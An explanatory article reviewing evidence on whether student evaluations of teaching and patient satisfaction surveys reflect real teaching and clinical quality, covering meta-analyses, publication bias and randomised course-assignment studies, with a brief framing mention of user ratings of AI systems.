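# Student and patient ratings of professional quality, and what they imply for user ratings of AI systems

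## What are student and patient ratings supposed to measure, and how is that tested?

A student evaluation of teaching (SET) is a questionnaire, usually given near the end of a course, on which students rate the teacher or the course. Health services run similar surveys of patients, and review websites collect star scores for teachers and clinicians. Both can use the results privately to learn how their work came across. Deans, insurers and governments also treat the results as evidence of quality when they decide on promotions, pay and budgets. This use assumes that students learn more from highly rated teachers and that highly rated hospitals practise better medicine. Researchers have tested this assumption for decades, and their estimates of the relationship range from moderately positive to zero, or negative in some studies of medicine. People may make the same assumption about an AI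 system's competence when users rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a star score, a survey answer or a vote between two answers.

### The questionnaires and who uses them

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, trace SET forms back to the 1920s and report that nearly all North American colleges and universities now use them. Students typically mark on a five-point scale how much they agree with statements about things like the clarity of explanations, the organisation of the course, and the teacher's fairness, enthusiasm and use of humour. The University of Illinois' *ICES Item Catalog* (2023) contains more than 600 items from which instructors and departments can assemble a form, and three of them appear on every form. For two of these, students rate "the instructor's overall teaching effectiveness" and the overall quality of the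 course, each from exceptionally low to exceptionally high. For the third, they answer "How much have you learned in this course?", from very little to a great deal.

The university then averages the answers. Temple University's *SFF Instructor Report* describes a hypothetical section of 17 students, of whom 15 respond to the statement "Overall, I learned a great deal from this course." Six strongly agree, five agree and four are neutral, so the mean is 4.1 out of 5. The instructor sees that figure beside the mean for the subject, which is also 4.1 in the example.

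Few people object when teachers use such averages as feedback. Uttl and colleagues call their use in hiring, firing, merit pay and promotion highly controversial, but it is common. SERC (2025), an education resource centre at Carleton College, cites work by Miller and Seldin from 2014 for the claim that US institutions rely on student evaluations more than on any other evidence of teaching. This reliance matters because teaching counts heavily in evaluating faculty. In a survey of deans published by the American Association of University Professors, 99.3% of colleges in 2010 treated classroom teaching as a major factor. Under Elon University's *Uses of the Data*, faculty members put their ratings into the files that committees use to decide tenure and promotion. Universities disagree about which questions suit these decisions. The University of Illinois recommends general items for promotion,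 salary and tenure decisions. Auburn University, in a document on its teaching surveys, tells units not to use questions about an instructor's overall effectiveness for those decisions, citing "poor reliability and validity".

American hospitals survey patients with HCAHPS, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems, which the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversee. The current form, HCAHPS's *Hospital Experience Survey* (2024), has 32 questions. Many are about how often something happened, such as "During this hospital stay, how often did nurses listen carefully to you?", and patients answer never, sometimes, usually or always. Patients also rate the hospital from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible) and say whether they would recommend it to friends and family.

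Hospitals or their contractors send the survey to a random sample of adult inpatients between 48 hours and six weeks after discharge (HCAHPS, 2024), and CMS has published each hospital's results since 2008. Medicare also withholds 2% of payments from participating hospitals, which can then earn incentive payments under its Value-Based Purchasing programme. The survey supplies one of the programme's four groups of measures, alongside clinical outcomes, safety and cost (Quality Reporting Center, 2025). From the 2030 programme year, nine survey measures will count equally, so the 0-to-10 rating will carry as much weight as communication with doctors (HCAHPS, 2024). *Patient-Satisfaction Surveys on a Scale of 0 to 10* (Junewicz and Youngner, 2015) cites a survey in which 59% of physicians reported a link between their pay and their patients' ratings.

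The research company Ipsos runs an annual survey of general practice patients in England for NHS England, the national body for the health service there. NHS England's *GP Patient Survey* (2026) covers patients' last contact with their practice, their last appointment and their overall experience. NHS England uses the results to prepare information packs for the regional partnerships that plan local care. In Ipsos' *2026 GP Patient Survey results released* (2026), 92.7% of patients had confidence and trust in the professional they last saw or spoke to, and 86.0% said that person was good at treating them with care and concern.

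Online reviews are less systematic. On sites such as Rate My Professors, Healthgrades or Google, people volunteer a star score and a comment, mainly to help others choose a course or a doctor. The sites don't sample students or patients, and a professional's average may rest on a few unusually pleased or angry people.

### Satisfaction, experience and quality

Patient satisfaction is how pleased patients say they are with their care. Patient experience is their report of what happened in it, such as how often nurses explained things clearly. *What Is Patient Experience?*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), ties satisfaction to whether care met the patient's expectations, so two patients with identical care may differ in satisfaction because one expected less. The online version of England's GP Patient Survey (2026) includes both kinds of question on one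 topic. Patients with a recent referral first report a fact, whether the practice offered them a choice of hospital, and then judge their experience of choosing on a scale from very good to very poor.

Questions about patients' experience also call for judgement, although Fry, in *What Is Patient Experience and How Does CAHPS Measure It?*, classes them as objective and satisfaction questions as subjective. Patients have to judge whether a doctor listened "carefully", and they will draw the line between "usually" and "always" in different places. HCAHPS also asks for an overall rating from 0 to 10, which may be why Junewicz and Youngner treat it as a patient-satisfaction survey, although its sponsors describe it as a survey of experience. Junewicz and Youngner add that satisfaction has no agreed definition. Patients may give the same high score because treatment improved their health, because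 they got a treatment they wanted but did not need, or because the staff were kind and the parking was easy.

Health researchers usually describe quality with a scheme from the physician Avedis Donabedian, who distinguished structure, process and outcome in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966). Structure is the setting of care, including its staff, equipment and organisation. Process is what clinicians do, such as whether they give a heart attack patient the right drug in time. Outcome is what happens to the patient. From here on, clinical quality means how well care follows evidence-based practice (process) and how patients fare medically (outcome). The scheme also fits teaching fairly well, with class size as structure, explaining and marking as process, and what students know afterwards as outcome.

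In this scheme, patient surveys mostly measure the part of process that patients see. Junewicz and Youngner point out that they generally leave out hospital infections, surgical complications, readmissions and deaths. Judging clinical quality from the scores therefore means inferring the rest of care from the part patients see.

### What a student or patient can and cannot judge

A patient can see the doctor's manner, the length of the wait and the state of the ward. To judge the medicine, she would also need to know how she would have fared with a different doctor, which she can't observe. A sore throat that clears up after antibiotics might well have cleared up without them. Similarly, a student who passes calculus can't observe how she would have done with another teacher.

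Economists call services of this kind credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot fully judge their quality even after receiving them. Earlier work had distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay from qualities that they discover in use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot assess even in normal use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. Darby and Karni were concerned about fraud, since the expert who diagnoses the fault often sells the repair, but such services are hard for buyers to rate even when everyone is honest.

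The word "fully" matters in that definition because patients and students have some evidence to go on. Junewicz and Youngner acknowledge that patients can tell whether a broken leg has healed or a pain has gone, though most care deals with chronic and complicated illness, where success is harder to see. Students have their marks and their own sense of having understood, but it is unclear how far they can trust that sense. Uttl and colleagues cite experiments by Kruger and Dunning in which Cornell students estimated their own rank in tests such as logic and grammar. The weakest students overrated themselves so badly that they thought work worth a D or an F deserved at least a B. The students were judging their own skill, not a teacher, so the result bears more on the question "How much have you learned?" than on the rest of a SET form.

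The HCAHPS survey misses some bad outcomes because it covers only patients who were alive at discharge and excludes those discharged to a hospice or nursing home.

On other matters, raters are the best source of information, and on some the only one, as AHRQ notes of patients. Patients can report whether they got help to the bathroom as soon as they wanted it, and whether anyone explained a new drug's side effects in words they could follow. Their answers are the measurement, and no medical record would improve on them. According to HCAHPS (2026), among patients who left US hospitals between April 2024 and March 2025, 87% said nurses always treated them with courtesy and respect, but only 48% said staff always described side effects in a way they could understand. That gap is worth a hospital manager's attention whether or not it is related to survival.

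A university committee drew a similar distinction for teaching in the Academic Senate's *Student Perceptions of Learning Experience Rationale and Broad Principles of Design*. It criticised a form that asked students to judge "educational effectiveness", because research had found such judgements open to bias and unreliable as a measure of teaching quality. But it described students as uniquely placed to report their own experience. Students and patients are owed respect, access and clarity, among other things, and ratings can be good evidence of whether they receive them, even if they turn out to be poor evidence about learning or medicine.

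### Correlation, reliability and case mix

Researchers test the larger claim by comparing the ratings with an independent measure of quality. They usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, a graph of one measure against the other is a rising straight line. At −1 the line falls, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. The square of r is the share of variance the two measures have in common, so an r of 0.5 means 25% shared variance, 0.3 means 9%, and 0.1 means 1%.

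Suppose that ratings and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. If r is 0, a teacher in the upper half of the ratings has a 50% chance of also being in the upper half for quality. That chance rises to about 60% if r is 0.3 and 67% if r is 0.5, so even in the last case a dean who relied on ratings alone would be wrong about one teacher in three.

Validity is how well a rating tracks the quality people take it to measure, and most of the studies below report it as a correlation. Reliability is how consistent the ratings are when people rate the same professional again. Hospitals are asked to collect at least 300 completed HCAHPS surveys a year, with the goal of a reliability of at least 0.8 on most measures. At 0.8, about four fifths of the variation between hospitals' scores reflects lasting differences between them, and the rest is noise. A very reliable score can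 still be invalid. For example, patients might rate a hospital highly every year because it has an attractive lobby, even though its infection rate is high.

Poor reliability does limit validity, however, because noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and an exam has one of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between teaching and ratings would produce an observed correlation of only 0.63, so a low correlation may be due to an unreliable exam.

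Another threat is case mix, meaning differences between the patients or students served that affect both ratings and outcomes. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have more deaths and more low ratings than an equally skilled neighbour, and a researcher who ignored this would wrongly conclude that patients had detected bad medicine. To reduce this problem, HCAHPS adjusts published scores using hospital records and patients' answers about themselves, such as their general health and education. It also adjusts for how patients were surveyed. These adjustments can account only for differences that have been recorded.

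It also matters whether the correlation is calculated from individual scores or from averages. Within one class, students who did well may rate the teacher higher than students who did badly, which would produce a correlation across individual students even if every teacher were equally good. Testing a claim about teachers or hospitals therefore requires comparing class or hospital averages. Averaging cancels out much of the difference between individual raters, so the correlation between averages is often larger than the one between individuals. It can even have the opposite sign. Averaging also leaves far less data, since a survey of 5,000 patients in 20 hospitals yields only 20 hospital averages.

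### The multisection study and value added

Researchers regard the multisection study as the best test of student ratings of teaching. Different teachers teach parallel sections of the same course, students rate them before the final exam, and all sections sit the same exam. The researcher then correlates each section's mean rating with its mean exam score. Using a common exam prevents teachers from appearing effective because they mark leniently, and collecting ratings beforehand prevents the exam results from influencing them. Ideally, students are assigned to sections at random.

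Take an invented course with five sections. The last two columns come into play further on.

| Section | Mean rating (1–5) | Mean exam score | Exam score expected from prior ability | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 70 | 69 | +1 |
| B | 3.7 | 66 | 68 | −2 |
| C | 4.0 | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| D | 4.3 | 68 | 70 | −2 |
| E | 4.6 | 74 | 73 | +1 |

The average rating is 4.0 and the average exam score is 70. Each section's difference from the average rating is multiplied by its difference from the average score. Section E contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, section D contributes 0.3 × −2 = −0.6, and the products for all the sections add up to 3.0. The squared differences add up to 0.9 for the ratings and 40 for the scores. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 0.9 × 40, so r = 3.0 / 6 = 0.50.

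With only five sections, this correlation is weaker support for the ratings than it appears. If section E had averaged 68 instead of 74, r would have been −0.14. A correlation across five sections has to reach about 0.88 to differ significantly from zero by conventional standards, and many real multisection studies have not been much larger.

A second problem, which adding sections would not solve, is that universities can rarely assign students at random, as Uttl and colleagues note. Students choose their sections by timetable, friends and reputation. If many of the able students choose section E, its exam average will be high whoever teaches it. Some researchers therefore estimate value added, a teacher's contribution to students' results after allowing for their prior ability. They use earlier marks or an entrance test to predict each student's exam score, subtract the prediction from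 the actual score, and average the differences across the section.

In the invented course, section E's students had an expected average of 73 and scored 74, so their teacher added one point, as did the lowest-rated teacher, in section A. The correlation between ratings and value added is exactly zero. The original correlation of 0.50 came entirely from differences in which students enrolled in each section. With other numbers, accounting for students' expected scores could have raised the correlation, for example if the best-liked teacher had drawn the weakest students.

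Value added depends on how accurately students' results are predicted. An entrance test doesn't measure motivation, so if motivated students seek out popular teachers, some of the effect of their motivation will still be credited to the teacher. Value added is also limited by the exam, since a teacher can raise scores by drilling students in the likely questions. In medicine, researchers similarly compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected from its patients' ages and illnesses. That prediction can also miss things that affect survival, such as a patient's frailty, which may never be recorded.

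## Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

The results of individual multisection studies vary widely. In the 97 that Uttl and colleagues collected, the correlation between a section's rating of its teacher and its exam results ranged from −0.94 to 0.92. Researchers therefore rely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. The first, in 1981, estimated the correlation at 0.43. Uttl and colleagues estimated it at about zero in 2017, and another team estimated it at 0.30 in 2026. Much of the drop from 0.43 to zero comes from two choices: how to treat very small studies, and whether to adjust for differences in students' ability.

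### The early meta-analyses

Peter Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) combined 41 reports on 68 multisection courses. On average, achievement correlated 0.43 with overall ratings of the instructor and 0.47 with overall ratings of the course, so ratings and achievement shared about a fifth of their variance. Cohen considered this strong support for using ratings to measure teaching. In his view, students could tell fairly well which teachers had taught them a lot and which had taught them little. Handbooks for new professors repeated the finding, and Google Scholar listed 949 works citing the paper when Uttl and colleagues checked.

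Cohen also found that the correlation was larger when an outside evaluator graded the exams, which counts against the idea that teachers earned both good ratings and good results by marking generously. But it was also larger when students knew their final grades before they rated the teacher. Those students may have been pleased with a good grade, so their ratings are weaker evidence that they had noticed good teaching.

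In 1989 Feldman used Cohen's collection to compare how strongly 31 dimensions of the rating forms, such as friendliness or fairness, correlated with achievement across 48 multisection studies. Ratings of preparation and organisation had the highest average correlation, at 0.57, followed by clarity at 0.56 and students' own view of what they had gained from the course at 0.46. These results are plausible, since a student can see whether a lecture is organised. However, they are the highest of 31 averages, so chance has probably raised them.

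Cohen and Feldman both gave every study equal weight, so a study of five sections counted as much as one of 75. More than a third of Cohen's studies had ten or fewer sections.

Clayson's 2009 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.33 between ratings and learning across 42 studies when each study counted equally. When he weighted the studies by their number of sections, the average fell to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. He suggested that the validity of ratings might vary with the teacher, the topic and the discipline.

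The weighted figure is wrong, however, because Clayson entered most of Cohen's meta-analysis as a single study with 35 sections and a correlation of 0.41, as Uttl and colleagues point out. In fact, 35 was the number of studies, which together had hundreds of sections. Clayson's total was 1,115 sections, so Cohen's evidence received only about 3% of the weight. If those 35 studies had contained 500 sections, with the same average correlation, the weighted figure would have been about 0.21.

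Correcting this mistake does not restore the higher estimate. After Uttl and colleagues removed the Cohen entry and one study without a common exam, the remaining 40 studies had a weighted average of 0.29, but the average among those with at least 30 sections was −0.02.

### How small studies inflate an average

Correlations based on a few sections are very unstable. In 1953 Bendig published two studies of introductory psychology, each with five sections. The correlation between ratings and exam results was 0.89 in one study and −0.80 in the other. In the largest study in Uttl and colleagues' collection, which covered 190 sections of microeconomics, it was 0.04.

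If researchers published every result, the high and low flukes from this instability would roughly cancel out. But authors and editors tend to prefer statistically significant results. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if at most 5% of studies would find one at least as extreme when there is no real relationship. The invented course with five sections needed a correlation of about 0.88 to be significant. With 30 sections, about 0.36 is enough.

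Suppose ratings have no relationship with learning, and researchers run 1,000 studies with five sections each. By chance, about 25 studies will find a correlation above 0.88, averaging 0.93. If journals publish all 25 and one in ten of the rest, the published correlations will average 0.17 rather than zero. The table repeats the calculation for larger studies.

| Sections in each study | Correlation needed for significance | Average of the 25 significant positive results | Average of all published results |
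|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The same editorial habit thus distorts a literature of five-section studies about four times as much as one of 100-section studies. It also explains why several of the small studies reported correlations around 0.9, when even a perfect relationship would yield only about 0.8 if ratings and exams each had a reliability of 0.8.

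Analysts call this tendency for small studies to report larger effects a small-study effect. They look for it by plotting each study's result against its precision. When studies are published regardless of their results, the small ones scatter widely but evenly around the average of the large ones. If low results from small studies have gone unpublished, the low side of the scatter is missing.

Analysts can correct for this in several ways, none of them certain to be right. In trim and fill, the analyst estimates how many studies are missing and adds imaginary ones to restore the symmetry. A simpler option is to average only the large studies. In a limit meta-analysis, the analyst fits a trend relating studies' results to their precision, then extends it to estimate what an infinitely large study would find.

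Uttl and colleagues applied these methods to the older collections. The limit meta-analysis reduced Cohen's main finding, the correlation for overall instructor ratings, from 0.43 to 0.27, which was still significantly above zero. The correlation for overall course ratings in Cohen's data fell from 0.47 to 0.11 and was no longer significant. Feldman's correlations for particular dimensions of teaching mostly disappeared, with preparation and organisation dropping from 0.57 to 0.05 and clarity from 0.56 to 0.11.

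### The 2017 meta-analysis

Uttl and colleagues then did a new search of their own, which ran to January 2016. They included only studies of college and university courses in which every section used the same rating form and the same objective measure of learning. The correlations also had to be calculated from section averages rather than from individual students. These rules excluded, for example, two studies of military training and two in which different instructors had taught different parts of one course. That left 97 studies from 51 articles.

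The researchers had correlations adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability for 34 of the 97, and used raw correlations for the other 63. They gave larger studies more weight in their averages and allowed the true correlation to vary between courses. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly what values are compatible with the data.

| Method | All 97 studies | The 34 studies that allowed for ability |
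|---|---|---|
| Average before correction | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.32) |
| Limit meta-analysis | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |
| Trim and fill | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Studies with 30 or more sections | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Most precise tenth of studies | 0.08 | −0.03 |

Across all the studies, correcting for small-study effects reduced the average correlation between ratings and learning from 0.23 to 0.12. At 0.12, ratings and learning share less than 2% of their variance.

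The 63 studies that did not control for students' ability had an average correlation of 0.30 before any correction for study size, significantly higher than the studies that did. We would expect this if able students tend to choose sections with popular teachers. In the 34 studies that controlled for ability, the correlation after correction for study size was −0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

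Uttl and colleagues concluded that students do not learn more from professors with higher ratings. Their results justify a slightly weaker conclusion, that any positive correlation is small. The confidence interval around −0.06 excludes anything close to Cohen's 0.43 but includes correlations of up to 0.07, and the average for studies with at least 30 sections was 0.08.

The result also depends on a few large studies. Three economics courses studied by Weinberg and Hashimoto supplied 394 of the roughly 1,040 sections in the 34 studies with ability controls. The correlations in those courses were 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. If economics students rate their teachers differently than other students do, the corrected average may describe economics better than French or chemistry.

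At the other extreme, two small studies found strong negative correlations. Capozza reported −0.94 in eight sections of macroeconomics, and Rodin and Rodin reported −0.75 in twelve sections of calculus. Excluding them raises the uncorrected average for studies with ability controls from 0.16 to 0.20, and its confidence interval no longer includes zero. The corrected average barely changes, from −0.06 to −0.05. The correction therefore implies little or no relationship, and only someone who rejects it can defend a modest one.

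The statistical test for a lopsided scatter gives some reason to accept the correction. The test was clearly significant in the full collection, and it became significant in the studies with ability controls once the two extreme results were removed. But a lopsided scatter can have causes other than selective publication. If the researchers who ran small studies used better questionnaires or supervised their exams more closely, the correction would remove a real difference along with the bias.

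The results of the studies with ability controls also varied more than chance would explain, and Uttl and colleagues attributed about 72% of that variation to real differences between the studies. Ratings may therefore correlate positively with learning in some courses and negatively in others, with an average correlation near zero. This would be little help to a dean, who rarely has results from a common exam to tell the two kinds of course apart.

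### Researchers who sold rating systems

Much of the older research came from people with a stake in the answer. In *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching and learning correlations*, Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019) checked the same 97 studies for such conflicts. Because the articles seldom declared them, Uttl and colleagues also searched the authors' other publications and CVs.

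In 15 studies, at least one author worked for or owned an organisation that sold rating systems. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.58 in these studies, compared with 0.18 in the other 82. It was 0.33 in studies by administrators who were likely to be responsible for evaluating faculty, 0.25 in studies by staff of teaching evaluation units, and 0.06 in the 43 studies with no identified tie of these kinds.

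The comparison has several confounds. The 15 studies came from only three research programmes, led by John Centra of the Educational Testing Service, Peter Frey, who founded Endeavor Information Systems, and Herbert Marsh, who was president of Evaluation, Testing and Research. The 15 studies averaged about 11 sections each, while the others averaged about 23. All 15 appeared before 1981. The average correlation was 0.31 in the 69 studies from before that year and 0.06 in the 28 later ones. Uttl, Cnudde and White tested these factors one at a time, so their averages cannot show how much of the gap each one explains.

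Their table of individual studies allows a rough check of whether size and date explain the difference. Among studies from before 1981 with fewer than 15 sections, the simple average is 0.61 for the 12 by authors with ties to sellers and 0.21 for the 28 by other authors. Size and date therefore don't seem to account for most of the difference, but this is far from conclusive because one of the two groups includes only three research programmes.

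Two explanations remain plausible. Sellers may not have published disappointing results, or may have chosen analyses that favoured their product. Or their forms may have been better than those other researchers used. Centra, Frey and Marsh had each developed a rating form, and a company that depends on such forms has good reason to refine them. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, but independent researchers could find out by testing the same forms in large multisection studies and committing to publish whatever they found.

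Researchers with a stake in ratings did not always find high correlations. Wilbert McKeachie chaired the psychology department at the University of Michigan and helped develop a rating form, yet his two largest studies produced correlations of 0.06 and −0.20. Professors without commercial ties may also have a stake, because students rate them too, and some might welcome evidence that the ratings are worthless. Uttl, Cnudde and White did not count this kind of interest.

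### The 2026 estimate and newer studies

In *A multilevel meta-analysis of student evaluations of teaching and academic achievement*, Şahin Kürşad, İlgün Dibek and Erdoğan (2026) analysed 241 correlations from 57 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between ratings and achievement. They described the relationship as modest, and ratings as neither arbitrary nor definitive indicators of learning.

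Each study supplied about four correlations on average. A study might report correlations for clarity, enthusiasm and the overall rating, all from the same students and the same exam. These results tend to be similar, so treating them as independent would make the average seem more precise than it is. A multilevel model avoids this by separating variation within studies from variation between them. Uttl and colleagues instead used one correlation from each study or averaged all those it reported.

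A multilevel model doesn't by itself correct for selective publication. If studies with disappointing results were never published, the average will be too high however carefully the analyst handles the correlations within each published study. The abstract by Şahin Kürşad and colleagues mentions checks on groups of studies that contained few results, but having few results in a group is a different problem from small-study effects. The abstract gives no average corrected for small-study effects, and none limited to studies with ability controls.

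The 2026 estimate of 0.30 is therefore more comparable to Uttl and colleagues' uncorrected 0.23 than to their −0.06. It also matches the 0.30 they found in studies without ability controls. The two teams may disagree less about the raw correlations than their conclusions suggest. If so, the higher 2026 figure would not refute the claim that selective publication and able students produce much of the relationship.

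The two averages could also differ because they include different studies. Uttl and colleagues required section averages and a common measure of learning, and a synthesis with looser criteria could produce a different figure. *Students' Evaluation of Teaching and Their Academic Achievement* (Sánchez, Gilar-Corbi and colleagues, 2020) used a large sample from Ecuador and analysed differences between class averages separately from differences between students in the same class.

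Newer studies have not settled the question. At Ecuador's National Polytechnic School, *Validation of a Short Scale for Student Evaluation of Teaching Ratings* reports a correlation of 0.26 between class sections' average ratings and their average final performance, which is lower than Cohen's figure but higher than Uttl and colleagues' corrected ones. *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* (Gilbert and Gilbert, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an observational study of a single institution, meaning that the researchers did not assign students to teachers. *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning* (Sangwa and Nsabiyumva, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion from a meta-analysis of 89 studies.

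In a later book chapter, Clayson suggested that ratings and learning may once have been related but no longer are. The fall in the correlation from 0.31 before 1981 to 0.06 afterwards fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with the view that the early studies were too small and too often done by people with a stake in the results.

### The case for the ratings

Defenders of student ratings have long cited the multisection studies. In 2007 Marsh wrote that these studies supported the validity of ratings perhaps more than any other area of research did. Benton and Cashin made a similar claim in 2012, when Benton worked for the IDEA Center, a nonprofit that sells a rating system. Both claims relied on the averages that the 2017 meta-analysis later revised. Other arguments for ratings do not depend on Cohen's 0.43.

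The correlation with exam results may understate how well students judge teaching. Sections of the same course follow the same outline, which may leave teachers little room to affect exam results. Suppose that teaching accounts for a quarter of the variance in sections' average exam scores, and that students' ability and chance account for the rest. Ratings that tracked teaching quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.5 with those averages, and an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a correlation of 0.4 with teaching quality.

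This argument can justify raising a small correlation to a moderate one, but it can't raise a correlation of zero. It also fits poorly with the evidence on ability. If differences in ability only added noise to the exam results, removing them should have raised the correlation with ratings. In Uttl and colleagues' collection, however, the studies that allowed for ability had lower correlations than the others. Those studies may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison doesn't support the argument.

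Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed recent studies that measured learning both at the end of a course and in later courses. The teachers with the highest ratings had contributed the most to learning as measured by end-of-course tests, but results in later courses showed the opposite. Research published well after Cohen's thus still gives some support for a positive relationship between ratings and end-of-course learning. Kornell and Hausman recommend keeping student ratings but not evaluating teachers on them alone.

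Defenders can also argue that an average across all rating forms understates how well the good ones work. On some forms, students report things they can observe, such as whether the teacher returned work on time, while on others they judge the teacher's effectiveness. A university with a carefully tested form might do better than the average, but it would need evidence from its own courses. The corrected results for Feldman's dimensions give little reason to expect that questions about organisation or clarity will predict learning any better than overall ratings do.

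Finally, an exam measures only part of what students gain from a course. Marsh, drawing on a scheme by Dunkin, counted both students' attitudes and their academic achievement among the products of teaching. A good statistics teacher might persuade nervous students to take a second course, or teach them to question a misleading graph, without raising the average mark on the final exam. Students may be well placed to notice such effects, but the correlations in these meta-analyses are no evidence that ratings reflect them, because they compare ratings only with achievement. A university that values these effects would have to measure them as well, for example by counting how many of each teacher's students take another course in the subject.

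## Do highly rated teachers prepare students better for later courses?

Students drilled for a final exam may forget most of the material within a year. Researchers at a few universities have therefore followed students into later courses that build on the first, such as physics after calculus. Drilling for the calculus exam helps much less in physics, where other teachers set a different exam. Kornell and Hausman drew on this kind of research in their review.

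The universities in these studies also assigned students to teachers at random, or nearly so. Random assignment makes the sections similar, on average, even in traits that an entrance test doesn't measure, such as motivation. It also helps if the later courses are compulsory. Otherwise, the students most confused by a bad calculus teacher might avoid physics, and their absence would make the teacher look better.

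### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Carrell and West used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar spread women and recruited athletes evenly across the sections of each course and otherwise assigned students at random. To check that the assignment was random, Carrell and West compared the real sections with 10,000 randomly simulated ones. Only 4 of their 160 tests found a significant departure from chance, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance alone.

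Every section of a course had the same syllabus and exam. In mathematics, the professors also shared the marking, with each marking one question for all students. Introductory calculus had no quizzes or assignments set by individual professors, so a lenient teacher had almost no way to raise a student's grade. Carrell and West therefore concentrated on this course and the nine compulsory courses that had it as a prerequisite, which included a second calculus course, statistics, physics and several kinds of engineering.

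They estimated each calculus professor's value added twice, first from students' marks in calculus and then from the same students' marks in later courses such as physics and engineering. They put marks on a common scale within each course and semester to make them comparable. Because professors taught several sections, the model could separate what a professor's sections had in common from chance differences between them. It also moved estimates based on little data towards the average, a technique called shrinkage.

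Carrell and West also checked that the assignment was random. A physics teacher cannot affect the calculus grades that students earned the year before, so any apparent effect would mean that the registrar had sorted students by ability. They found no such effect. In American schools, which do not assign pupils at random, the economist Jesse Rothstein had found that fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on fourth-grade scores.

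Calculus professors made a similar difference to current and later results. With a professor one standard deviation better than average, students' marks were about 0.05 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.6% of the final mark. But the professors who helped most in calculus were not the ones who helped most afterwards. Carrell and West expressed this as

later effect = ρ × current effect + extra,

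where ρ (rho) is the share of the current effect that lasts, and "extra" is anything the professor teaches that the calculus exam misses. Dividing the covariance of the two effects (−0.0004) by the variance of the current effect (0.0028) gives ρ = −0.14. If students had kept everything they gained in calculus, ρ would be 1. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that ρ is below zero, but it gives no sign that the gains lasted.

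Carrell and West then compared both effects with the professors' average ratings, which came from 237 sections of introductory calculus. For each question, the table shows the difference in a professor's effect associated with a rating one point higher, in standard deviations of the professors' effects.

| Rating question | Effect on the current course | Effect on later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | 0.51 | −0.46 |
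| Value of questions and problems raised | 0.70 | −0.59 |
| Knowledge of the material | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | 0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | 0.54 | −0.45 |

All the positive figures are significant at the 5% level. Three of the negative figures are too, and the other three are significant only at the 10% level. Students' ratings of how much they had learned predicted their performance in later courses no better than their answers to other questions. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

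The negative figures look more damaging than they are because their unit is the spread among professors, who did not differ much. One extra rating point corresponds to a difference of at most about 0.03 standard deviations in a student's later marks, or roughly a quarter of a mark out of 100. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.84 to −0.06 for the question about effectiveness.

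The findings in the two columns are related. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by their effects in the current course and in later courses, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68, so anything associated with a high place in one will tend to be associated with a low place in the other. Ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with current effects and −0.31 with later ones. A correlation of about −0.24 with later effects would be expected even if ratings were related to them only through current effects. However, the −0.68 is doubtful, because the variances and covariance in the underlying model imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between the two effects. The rankings are based on shrunken estimates and may exaggerate the conflict.

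In a 2008 version covering all subjects, Carrell and West had called ratings only "poor predictors" of later achievement. That conclusion is safer than the negative result for calculus, because it rests on several courses that showed no positive relationship. Calculus does have the cleanest data, since chemistry and physics professors could set some of their own assignments and mark their own students' exams, but it is only one course.

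### Bocconi University

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, did a similar study at Bocconi, a private university in Milan. They followed students who entered in 1998 to take degrees in management, economics, or law and management. This was the only year group in their data that the university randomly assigned to a new class for each compulsory course. Teachers of the same course followed one syllabus and used one exam. Because they usually marked their own students' papers, subject to a check by the course coordinator, the researchers judged them by how their students did in later courses.

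In a July 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues estimated that students of the best teacher later scored an average of 23% of a standard deviation higher than students of the worst, a gap of about 3% of the average grade. They estimated that this was worth about €14 a month in starting salary. Another version from the same year put the gap at about 43% of a standard deviation, so its size is uncertain. All three versions measure teachers' effectiveness by their students' later coursework, and the July draft and the published article both report that more effective teachers tended to receive lower ratings. Teachers whose students got high grades in the teachers' own exams received better ratings.

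Braga and colleagues explained this with a model in which good teachers make students work hard, and students rate a course on their overall experience, including both the grade and the effort. Weaker students find the effort harder, so they may give low ratings to a teacher who is helping them. If so, ratings should match teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with more able students, and the researchers found that they did. They also found that ratings were lower on cold and rainy days, which fits the idea that ratings partly reflect how students feel when they fill in the form.

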